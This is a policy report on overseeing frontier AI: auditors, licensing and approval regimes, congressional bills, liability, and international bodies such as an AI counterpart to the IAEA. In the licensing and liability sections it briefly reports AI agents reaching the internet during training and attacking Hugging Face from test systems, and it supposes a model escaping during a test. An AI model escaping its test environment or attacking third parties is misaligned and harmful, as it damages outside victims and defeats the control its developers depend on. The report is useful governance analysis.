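Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, respond to new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for systems that change daily. A permanent team like METR's at Anthropic is better placed to do this than one that visits once a year.

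### The auditors promised for 31 December

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. A company starting from nothing could probably obtain an AAL-1 audit of one model within a few weeks. In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, using ten business days of access to the model. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

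Anthropic is the best placed of the six to reach AAL-2, because METR's team already has broad access. But METR's published work deals mainly with misalignment and automated research, which cover only part of the four categories of risk, so other evaluators would have to examine theft and misuse to the same depth. At the other companies, an auditor that arrives in late December could hardly finish reviewing the whole organisation before the board meetings planned for January. Those boards will probably see a work plan or a narrow test result instead.

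There may not be enough auditors either. If each of the six companies wanted its own team of six, they would need 36 people with rare skills, almost as many as work on the AI Office's safety team. The companies could instead hire large consulting or accounting firms, which have the staff but much less experience of testing models for dangerous abilities. A consortium, with one firm checking security and a specialist group testing the models, would be a reasonable compromise.

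The accord's wording allows each company to do much less. Mascellino reports that it calls for an external "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire a firm that tests its models but never examines the company's decisions, records or security. The accord does make the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problems auditors find. But the companies still choose their auditors, and the accord does not specify who may dismiss them or whether they can publish their findings.

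Each company could publish its contract with the auditor, leaving out only the fees and security details. Readers could then see which models and risks the audit covers, what the auditor may examine, whether the company can edit the report, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Without those terms, readers will learn little about how thorough the audit will be from an announcement on 31 December that a company has engaged an auditor.

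## Whether governments should authorise powerful models

Even if an auditor finds that Northmere, the hypothetical developer with the hacking model, has weak safeguards, Northmere can still release the model. Authorisation gives that decision to a public body and makes releasing the model without the body's permission illegal.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for government licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed it as one way to enforce safety standards, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and a model can spread quickly once someone copies it. OpenAI was also asking for licences at the time. Licensing then lost support, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, a milder approach. The break-ins of 2026 revived interest in licensing.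 By early December, members of Congress had proposed three measures that would let the US government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before release.

### Kinds of permission

A law can require permission at several points, and it can also let officials step in without requiring permission at all.

- **Licence for the company.** Northmere must qualify before it works on frontier models, much as a bank must before it takes deposits. The regulator examines its security, staff and governance, and can withdraw the licence.
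- **Permit for a training run.** Northmere submits its plan before training starts. The regulator can set conditions on security and computing power, but it has no finished model to test.
- **Approval for internal deployment.** Northmere's staff and agents cannot use the finished model until the regulator agrees.
- **Approval for release.** Northmere can use the model itself but cannot sell access or publish the weights without approval.
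- **Power to halt.** Northmere needs no permission, but officials can order it to stop training, using or selling the model.

A power to halt lets the developer go ahead until the regulator objects, so it is not authorisation in the strict sense. An approval rule requires the developer to convince the regulator that the model is safe enough, whereas a power to halt requires the regulator to notice the danger and usually to prove it. When test results are unclear, as they often are for frontier models, an approval rule keeps the model off the market and a power to halt leaves it on sale. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than any other detail of a law.

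An order to halt also works only if the developer can still switch the model off. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could order a shutdown or restrict a risky model. A shutdown order would work for a model on Northmere's own servers, but not for weights that other people have already downloaded.

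### The argument for approval

The case for making developers wait for approval has five premises:

1. Some models could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers do not have enough reason to hold those models back.
3. Tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones.
4. A public body can run or check the tests in time.
5. The harm avoided is worth more than the cost of delay.

If one of them is false, a weaker tool such as disclosure or audit may still be justified, but approval is not.

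Critics of the claim about severe harm point out that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, and that the attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. But a government that waits for a catastrophe cannot reverse it, and one is now easy to imagine because Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system. This reply is most persuasive for open weights, because a company cannot withdraw them after release as it can a model that it runs itself. Even then, withdrawing a model does not undo an attack that has already happened.

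Developers sometimes hold back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September. But restraint is expensive, and the pressure against it is growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, many of which commit it for years. They also report that Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace in September, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Government approval would be useful even if most developers were careful, because a single careless release can cause serious harm.

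The claim about tests is the weakest of the five. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the tests needed for catastrophic risks "don't exist yet". It concludes that government should license private verifiers who will compete to invent them, but the lack of tests also counts against approval by anyone, since a regulator without good tests would be guessing. A regulator could refuse Northmere on the evidence of 55 working attacks, but could not certify a model with only two as safe.

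A regulator can partly get around this by approving releases in stages. It could let 50 vetted security firms use Northmere's model for two months, look at what they did with it, and then decide on wider access. The early users would reveal abilities that the tests had missed, while the regulator could still withdraw the model. Staged approval offers much less protection with open weights, because publishing them is a single irreversible step.

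Authorisation also depends on the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint for federal rules in which CAISI would oversee assessments before release. It warns that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An overworked agency will approve models by default if the law lets developers proceed after a short deadline, and it will hold up safe models if the law sets no deadline.

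The small number of developers makes this manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. More funding would also help. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, provide extra income from fees, and let it pay experts above the normal government scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

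### When a review is worth the delay

Nobody knows the numbers needed to settle the last premise, but a simple formula shows which ones matter. A review before release pays for itself if

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *C*

where:

- *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous;
- *s* is the chance that the review catches a dangerous model and stops it;
- *H* is the harm that a dangerous model would do;
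- *f* is the chance that the review wrongly holds up a safe model;
- *D* is the cost of holding up a safe model;
- *C* is the cost of the review itself, including the routine wait.

The left side is the harm the review is expected to prevent, and the right side is its expected cost. In an invented example, with *H*, *D* and *C* in millions of dollars, one model in a hundred is dangerous and would do $1 billion of harm (*p* = 0.01, *H* = 1,000). The review wrongly holds up one safe model in ten, at a cost of $20 million each time (*f* = 0.1, *D* = 20), and every review costs $2 million (*C* = 2).

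If the review catches 60% of dangerous models, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6. The expected cost is 0.99 × 0.1 × 20 + 2 = 3.98, so the benefit exceeds the cost. If the review catches only 30%, the benefit falls to 3, which is less than the cost. The review breaks even when it catches just under 40% of dangerous models.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
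| Catches 60% of dangerous models | 6 | 3.98 | Yes |
| Catches 30% | 3 | 3.98 | No |
| Catches 60%, but holds up 30% of safe models | 6 | 7.94 | No |
| Catches 60%, but the routine wait adds 3 to the cost of each review | 6 | 6.98 | No |
| Catches 60%, but half the harm happens anyway because a rival releases a similar model | 3 | 3.98 | No |
| Catches 30%, but a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm | 30 | 3.98 | Yes |

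Suppose the regulator in the first row reviews 100 models. On average, one is dangerous, and the regulator has a 60% chance of catching it. It also holds up about ten safe ones. About 94% of its refusals are therefore mistakes, but the system still does more good than harm, because a dangerous release does 50 times as much harm as a mistaken delay. The regulator would face constant complaints from developers, nearly all of them justified, and might well lose its powers before it caught a dangerous model.

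The last row shows how easily the size of the possible harm can dominate the result. Supporters of approval can justify almost any review by assuming a large enough catastrophe, and opponents can reject almost any review by assuming a small enough chance of one. Debating the accuracy of the tests is more useful because a regulator can measure it. The regulator could have one team train several models with hidden hacking abilities, mix them with harmless models, and count how many of each kind a second team flags.

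The calculation should also credit the regulator only with catching dangers that the developer would have missed or ignored. If Northmere would have held its model back anyway, official review adds cost without preventing any harm.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Governments already require approval for several dangerous products. In the United States, the rules for three of them work as follows.

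| | What the company must show | What the regulator examines | Checks after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | That the drug is safe and effective for its intended use | Laboratory studies and controlled trials on patients | Reports of side effects, and withdrawal if necessary |
| Aircraft | That the design meets detailed airworthiness rules | Engineering analyses, ground tests and test flights | Orders to repair or ground aircraft |
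| Nuclear plants | That the design, site and operator meet safety rules | Accident analyses, security and emergency plans | Inspectors who work at the plant |

The company bears the burden of proof in all three industries. Medicine also has an early checkpoint that resembles approval for internal deployment. A company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for the first human trial and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial.

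The best-known success of drug approval came in 1960 and 1961, when Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not supplied enough evidence of safety. In countries that allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Patients also die while useful drugs await approval, but they are much harder to identify. The public blames officials for a harmful approval but rarely notices a harmful delay, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, and might delay a model that could have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did.

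An approved drug remains the same molecule, whereas developers change their AI models almost weekly. A drug trial also measures the effect that the regulator cares about in the people who will take the drug, while a test of an AI model covers only a small part of what millions of users will try. Nuclear regulators can use numerical benchmarks that AI regulators lack, such as the American one that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. But nuclear licensing is slow. The licence review for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete.

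Aviation offers the most useful warning, because its regulator relied heavily on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved Boeing employees do much of its certification work. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not learn of the change in time, and the manuals did not explain the system to pilots.

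Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after faulty sensor readings triggered the software. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so.

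Delegation had advantages, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA and the agency could not have afforded to replace them. But it depended on Boeing telling the FAA about an important change. The same problem could arise at Northmere if a regulator approved the model after 28 working attacks and the company then trained it further on programming. Approval should therefore lapse after a substantial change, and the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise one. The FAA's delay after the first crash shows that officials may also hesitate to use a power to halt, even when their own analysis supports using it.

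### The three proposals in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the frontier provisions of their Great American AI Act as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since proposed a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Two stronger proposals followed in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

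*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
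| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Approval before release | Government standards, with tests before internal or external deployment | Outside assessment, without binding federal safety standards |
| What government can block | Any covered release, by withholding approval | A release that seems unacceptably dangerous, plus emergency halts | Dangerous models |
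| Direct limits on the pace of progress | No | Yes | No |

Suppose Northmere trains a much larger successor to its hacking model, one that all three laws cover. Under MONITOR, a private verifier would assess the model, and Northmere could not release it until the government approved. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. MONITOR would also replace the current secret review with a statutory procedure that Northmere could read in advance.

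Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be working inside Northmere, and they would test the model before the company's own staff could deploy it. The model would have to meet government standards. Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", which puts the burden of proof on the company. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the law would include civil penalties and due process.

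The FRONTIER Act would leave Northmere the most freedom. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supported the July version and described its two outside checks. A licensed verifier would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. The Commerce Department would intervene only if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defined this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" and set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning.

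That version also gave officials 180 days to write rules on what frameworks must contain, how verifiers are licensed, and what counts as a substantial change to a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The rule on substantial changes addresses the problem the FAA had with Boeing's software.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that they can adapt faster than a federal agency. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls them "inherently more agile". In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, argues that a competitive market of verifiers will work better than rules fixed in law. But industry is divided. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that audits under the June draft could expose trade secrets. Government evaluators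 would still pose that risk, but they would not be seeking private clients.

### Speed, delay and the word "imminent"

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. CAISI could require a developer to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into developing its models. For example, it might forbid Northmere from more than tripling its training compute each year. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

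Limits on compute or capability would have the same weaknesses as the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. A national limit would also leave foreign developers free to continue. It could still solve part of the problem American executives described in September, because each would know that the others had to slow down too.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone keeps doubling at the rate UK AISI found, it will grow almost fivefold in that time. A shorter first phase, with tests only for cyberattacks and biological weapons, would let officials begin with the risks they understand best.

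Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

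The bill would therefore give officials a clear power but require them to prove a great deal before using it. Northmere's 55 working attacks might not be enough, because officials would also have to show that someone was about to use them on a huge scale. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contains sensible policies it has promoted since June. A high standard of proof protects developers from arbitrary orders, but if a release cannot be reversed, officials who wait until harm is imminent may act too late.

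None of the three congressional proposals is law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that, in mid-September, senators from both parties expected no early vote on the AI bills then before them. Senator Mark Warner explained that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects of bills they sponsor, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

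### A foreign open model and a model nobody sells

Suppose a Chinese company posts the weights of a powerful hacking model on a server outside the United States. The company has no American office and does not apply for approval. The US government could forbid American websites from hosting the weights and American businesses from using them. Law-abiding firms would comply, but a criminal who had downloaded the model would not, and an emergency order to the developer would change nothing.

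Requiring approval at home can still be useful. If foreign open models are six months behind, refusing Northmere's release gives software makers at most six months to repair the flaws its model can find, so officials should use that time to get the model to defenders. If the foreign model is just as good, refusing the release may prevent almost no harm while depriving defenders of a useful tool. The regulator should compare each model with what attackers can already download, and the result will change from month to month.

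The other hard case is IM1, OpenAI's unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered it. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition asked Congress to have models examined before both internal and external deployment. The draft SAFE AI Act takes this approach.

Even that might have come too late, because an agent first reached the internet during training, before OpenAI could have presented a finished model for approval. The later attack began during the kind of test an approval system would require. More testing can therefore create the danger officials want to prevent, unless the law also sets standards for where developers train and test. A company licence or a training permit could include such standards. For IM1, a rule requiring isolated computers would have been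 more useful than a decision about release.

### Liability instead of permission

A government could instead let developers release models without authorisation and rely on liability. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused might choose the same review voluntarily. Under the invented numbers above, a review that catches 60% of dangerous models costs a developer $3.98 million and saves it $6 million in expected damages.

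This works only if victims recover at least about two-thirds of their losses. If they can prove only half, the review saves the developer an expected $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. In a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer, victims might recover far less.

American states have mostly moved away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that bills after California's failed SB 1047 put more weight on transparency. Members of Congress are now taking up liability again. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

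The word "unintended" makes such a rule much better suited to loss of control than to misuse. Hugging Face could use it against OpenAI, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A hospital might not be able to use it against Northmere if a criminal had told the model to break in, because the model would have done what its user intended.

Liability and approval can also work together, provided that approval does not excuse the developer. In 2008, the US Supreme Court blocked many lawsuits over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but in 2009 it let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the agency had approved. If approval protected Northmere from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that liability without a blanket exemption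 would give the other duties consequences, but it criticises the blueprint for stating this only as a principle.

### Which institution should decide

An existing agency could start soonest. CAISI already has testers and relationships with the developers, although it has little experience of writing rules or punishing companies. In 2025, senators proposed putting an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records. The department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons and routinely handle secrets. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the bill would forbid developers that do not take part from deploying their systems, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

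A new regulator could concentrate on safety without also having to promote the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs for nuclear power until Congress separated them in 1974, after years of criticism that it put promotion first. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because part of its job is to help American companies sell their products. An earlier Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power. But a new office would need a year or more to hire experts and write rules, and the three current proposals compromise by placing a new regulator inside Commerce.

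Security services know most about foreign hackers and can protect test questions and investigations into stolen models. The National Security Agency already decides which models count as covered under the voluntary US framework. But a security service has its own interest in using hacking tools, and its decisions would be as hard to check as those made under the present secret framework. It is therefore better suited to advising on the danger than to deciding who may sell a model.

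The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan gave the final decision to a court. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to block it. A judge is independent of both the company and the president, hears both sides and gives reasons. But judges know little about AI, and a case can take months. The government would also bear the burden of proof, which is a serious drawback when the tests are uncertain and the company is about to put the weights online.

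A regulator could be allowed to stop a release for, say, 14 days on reasonable suspicion. To extend the order, it would have to persuade a judge, who is outside the government's chain of command, and would present any classified evidence in a closed hearing. An official's mistake could therefore delay Northmere's product by two weeks but not block it indefinitely. Publishing open weights can't be undone, so for those Congress could instead require the developer to persuade the regulator before publishing anything.

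## International institutions for AI oversight

A national regulator can block Northmere's release, but it has no authority over a developer in another country. Supporters of international institutions argue that this limit matters for three reasons. People abroad can use a model online or download its weights. Strict countries may fear that developers will leave for more lenient ones. And an accident in one country can harm people elsewhere who had no say in that country's rules.

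### Do national rules fall short?

The argument about borders is strongest for open-weight models and models that a foreign company uses only internally. It is weaker for models that a company sells through its own servers, because a country can set conditions for anything sold to its residents, as the EU does.

AI accidents already cross borders. In 2026, OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on a disused German wiki. At a UN summit in Barbados that November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados could write that liability into its own law, but it would need the developer's home country to help collect money from a company with no assets on the island.

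There is much less evidence that strict rules drive developers away. European rules have delayed some products. Google opened Bard, its early chatbot, to EU users almost four months after opening it in the United States and Britain, and Meta's AI assistant reached the EU about 18 months after its American launch. Both delays followed questions from data-protection authorities, so they are weak evidence about the effect of frontier safety rules.

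A company can also delay a product without moving the laboratory that builds it. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice, and it has asked California, its home state, to strengthen SB 53.

Moving would not free OpenAI from its EU duties, because those duties depend on where a company sells a model. A licence for training or internal use would give developers more reason to leave, since they could avoid it by doing the work elsewhere. No major AI power has imposed such a licence, so nobody knows how many developers would leave. The fear of falling behind has had a clearer effect on governments. President Trump postponed his May 2026 order on model testing partly because he worried about competition with China.

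### What an international body could do

| Function | What the body would do | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Give all governments the same summary of the evidence | A UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Common standards | Agree on how to test models and which safeguards they need | Joint work by national institutes, but no binding standard |
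| Exchange of incident reports | Pass warnings from one country to the others | Promises to share more |
| Inspection | Send its own staff into companies and data centres | Nothing |
| Authorisation | Decide whether a developer may train or release a model | Nothing |

If Northmere's model escaped during a test, a scientific body might discuss the case in its next report, while an incident exchange could warn hospitals abroad the same day. Only a body with inspection powers could find out whether Northmere had described the escape honestly.

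### Two scientific assessments

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). It summarises evidence and cannot tell governments what to do. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether systems acted alone or people misused them.

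The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. This is a gain for countries that use frontier models but do not build them, although the meeting cannot bind anyone.

Governments commissioned the older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which does not recommend particular policies. The two assessments overlap, but some duplication is useful when the evidence is uncertain, because governments can see where independent groups agree. Both rely on published research and on what developers disclose, so neither group could have examined, for example, the passages that Anthropic left out of its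 public risk report.

### The network of national institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include UK AISI and CAISI, but not China.

The institutes have run joint exercises in which several of them test the same model and compare methods. These comparisons matter because the institutes must understand why their scores differ before a common standard can be useful. But the network cannot require developers to provide models, and each member has only the access its own government can obtain.

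### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal calls for companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

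They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. This request is well short of asking them to found a monitoring body. Governments would first have to agree on the thresholds and on who measures whether a model has crossed them. If Northmere's model crossed a hacking threshold, the institution would also need some assurance that Northmere or its government would report it.

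The appeal had 22 signatories at launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, support had grown to 21 countries and the Commission, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The first signatories did not include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, or Britain, France, India and Japan.

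### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the first signatories. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as did four research and civil-society groups.

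Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the Canadian list but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The signatories made five main promises:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository.
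- **Shutdown.** Developers will maintain ways to stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Outside testing.** Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- **Incidents.** The signatories want to share timely information about serious incidents and will explore whether a new mechanism would help.
- **Whistleblowers.** Governments will offer confidential channels to people who report systemic risks.

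The shutdown promise is the most valuable of these because it covers unreleased models like OpenAI's IM1. The promise on outside testing is weaker, since a developer can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it also lacks shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The version on the French president's website, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not, and neither creates a body to carry it out.

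Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed by 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market. This would give developers that have not signed a strong reason to do so, but legislators would first have to replace phrases such as "where appropriate" with duties a court could enforce.

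### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, at the end of the summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot afford to do this work.

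Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. That would go further than the EU's Code of Practice, which sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

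The timetable is ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not yet chosen a successor when the summit met. The General Assembly could endorse a framework by majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind governments. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

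In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended several steps, including an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office, according to a UN press release. It did not recommend an agency with inspection powers at that stage.

### The EU, the United States and China

The EU favours international rules, and von der Leyen signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal to explore a new institution. But the Commission is on neither early list of Paris signatories, although three EU members are on both.

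The Trump administration opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. In September 2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by such bodies to assert central control over the technology. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointment of the UN panel's members. That September, Guterres warned about the risks of AI after Trump had played them down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The administration has since relied on its voluntary accord with American developers. It still takes part in the network of national institutes, so it objects more to international authority than to technical cooperation.

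China is more supportive of new institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that China is also among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported network to help others build AI expertise. The November report by the World Internet Conference, led mainly by Chinese institutions, recommends coordinated verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and compare them over time. The report is not an official Chinese government position, and none of these steps commits China to admitting foreign inspectors to its laboratories.

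### An atomic energy agency for AI

Many proposals for inspection take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model, including the one OpenAI made in 2023. The agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

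Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 101 kg, 9 kg is missing, more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and dust samples to detect undeclared work.

An AI agency could count advanced chips, visit data centres, and compare the available computing power with the training runs a company had declared. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.54 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of that peak. If the company can account for only 1.3 × 10²⁶, the missing 2.4 × 10²⁵ would be enough to train Northmere's hacking model twice.

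| Share of peak speed | Operations in 90 days | Missing from the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | None |
| 40% | 1.54 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.92 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

Inspectors could not tell whether anything was missing if they had to guess how heavily a company's chips had been used. They would therefore need records of chip use that the company could not alter, and researchers are still studying how to produce them.

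Even perfect records would leave important differences from nuclear inspection:

- **Copying.** Plutonium can be in only one place at a time. A thief can copy a model's weights while every chip stays where it was.
- **A moving threshold.** The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.
- **Ordinary use.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from the company's own test systems. A correct count of its chips would not have revealed the danger.
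- **The leading powers.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not inspect their weapons programmes. An AI agency with a similar exemption for the United States and China would miss most frontier developers.

The comparison with nuclear oversight partly holds. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start from sales records, and a very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The nuclear system also offered countries help with civilian technology in return for inspections. Belfield suggests a stronger incentive for AI. An international agency would certify national regulators, and only countries with certified regulators could import advanced chips. This could work on importers, but it would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips.

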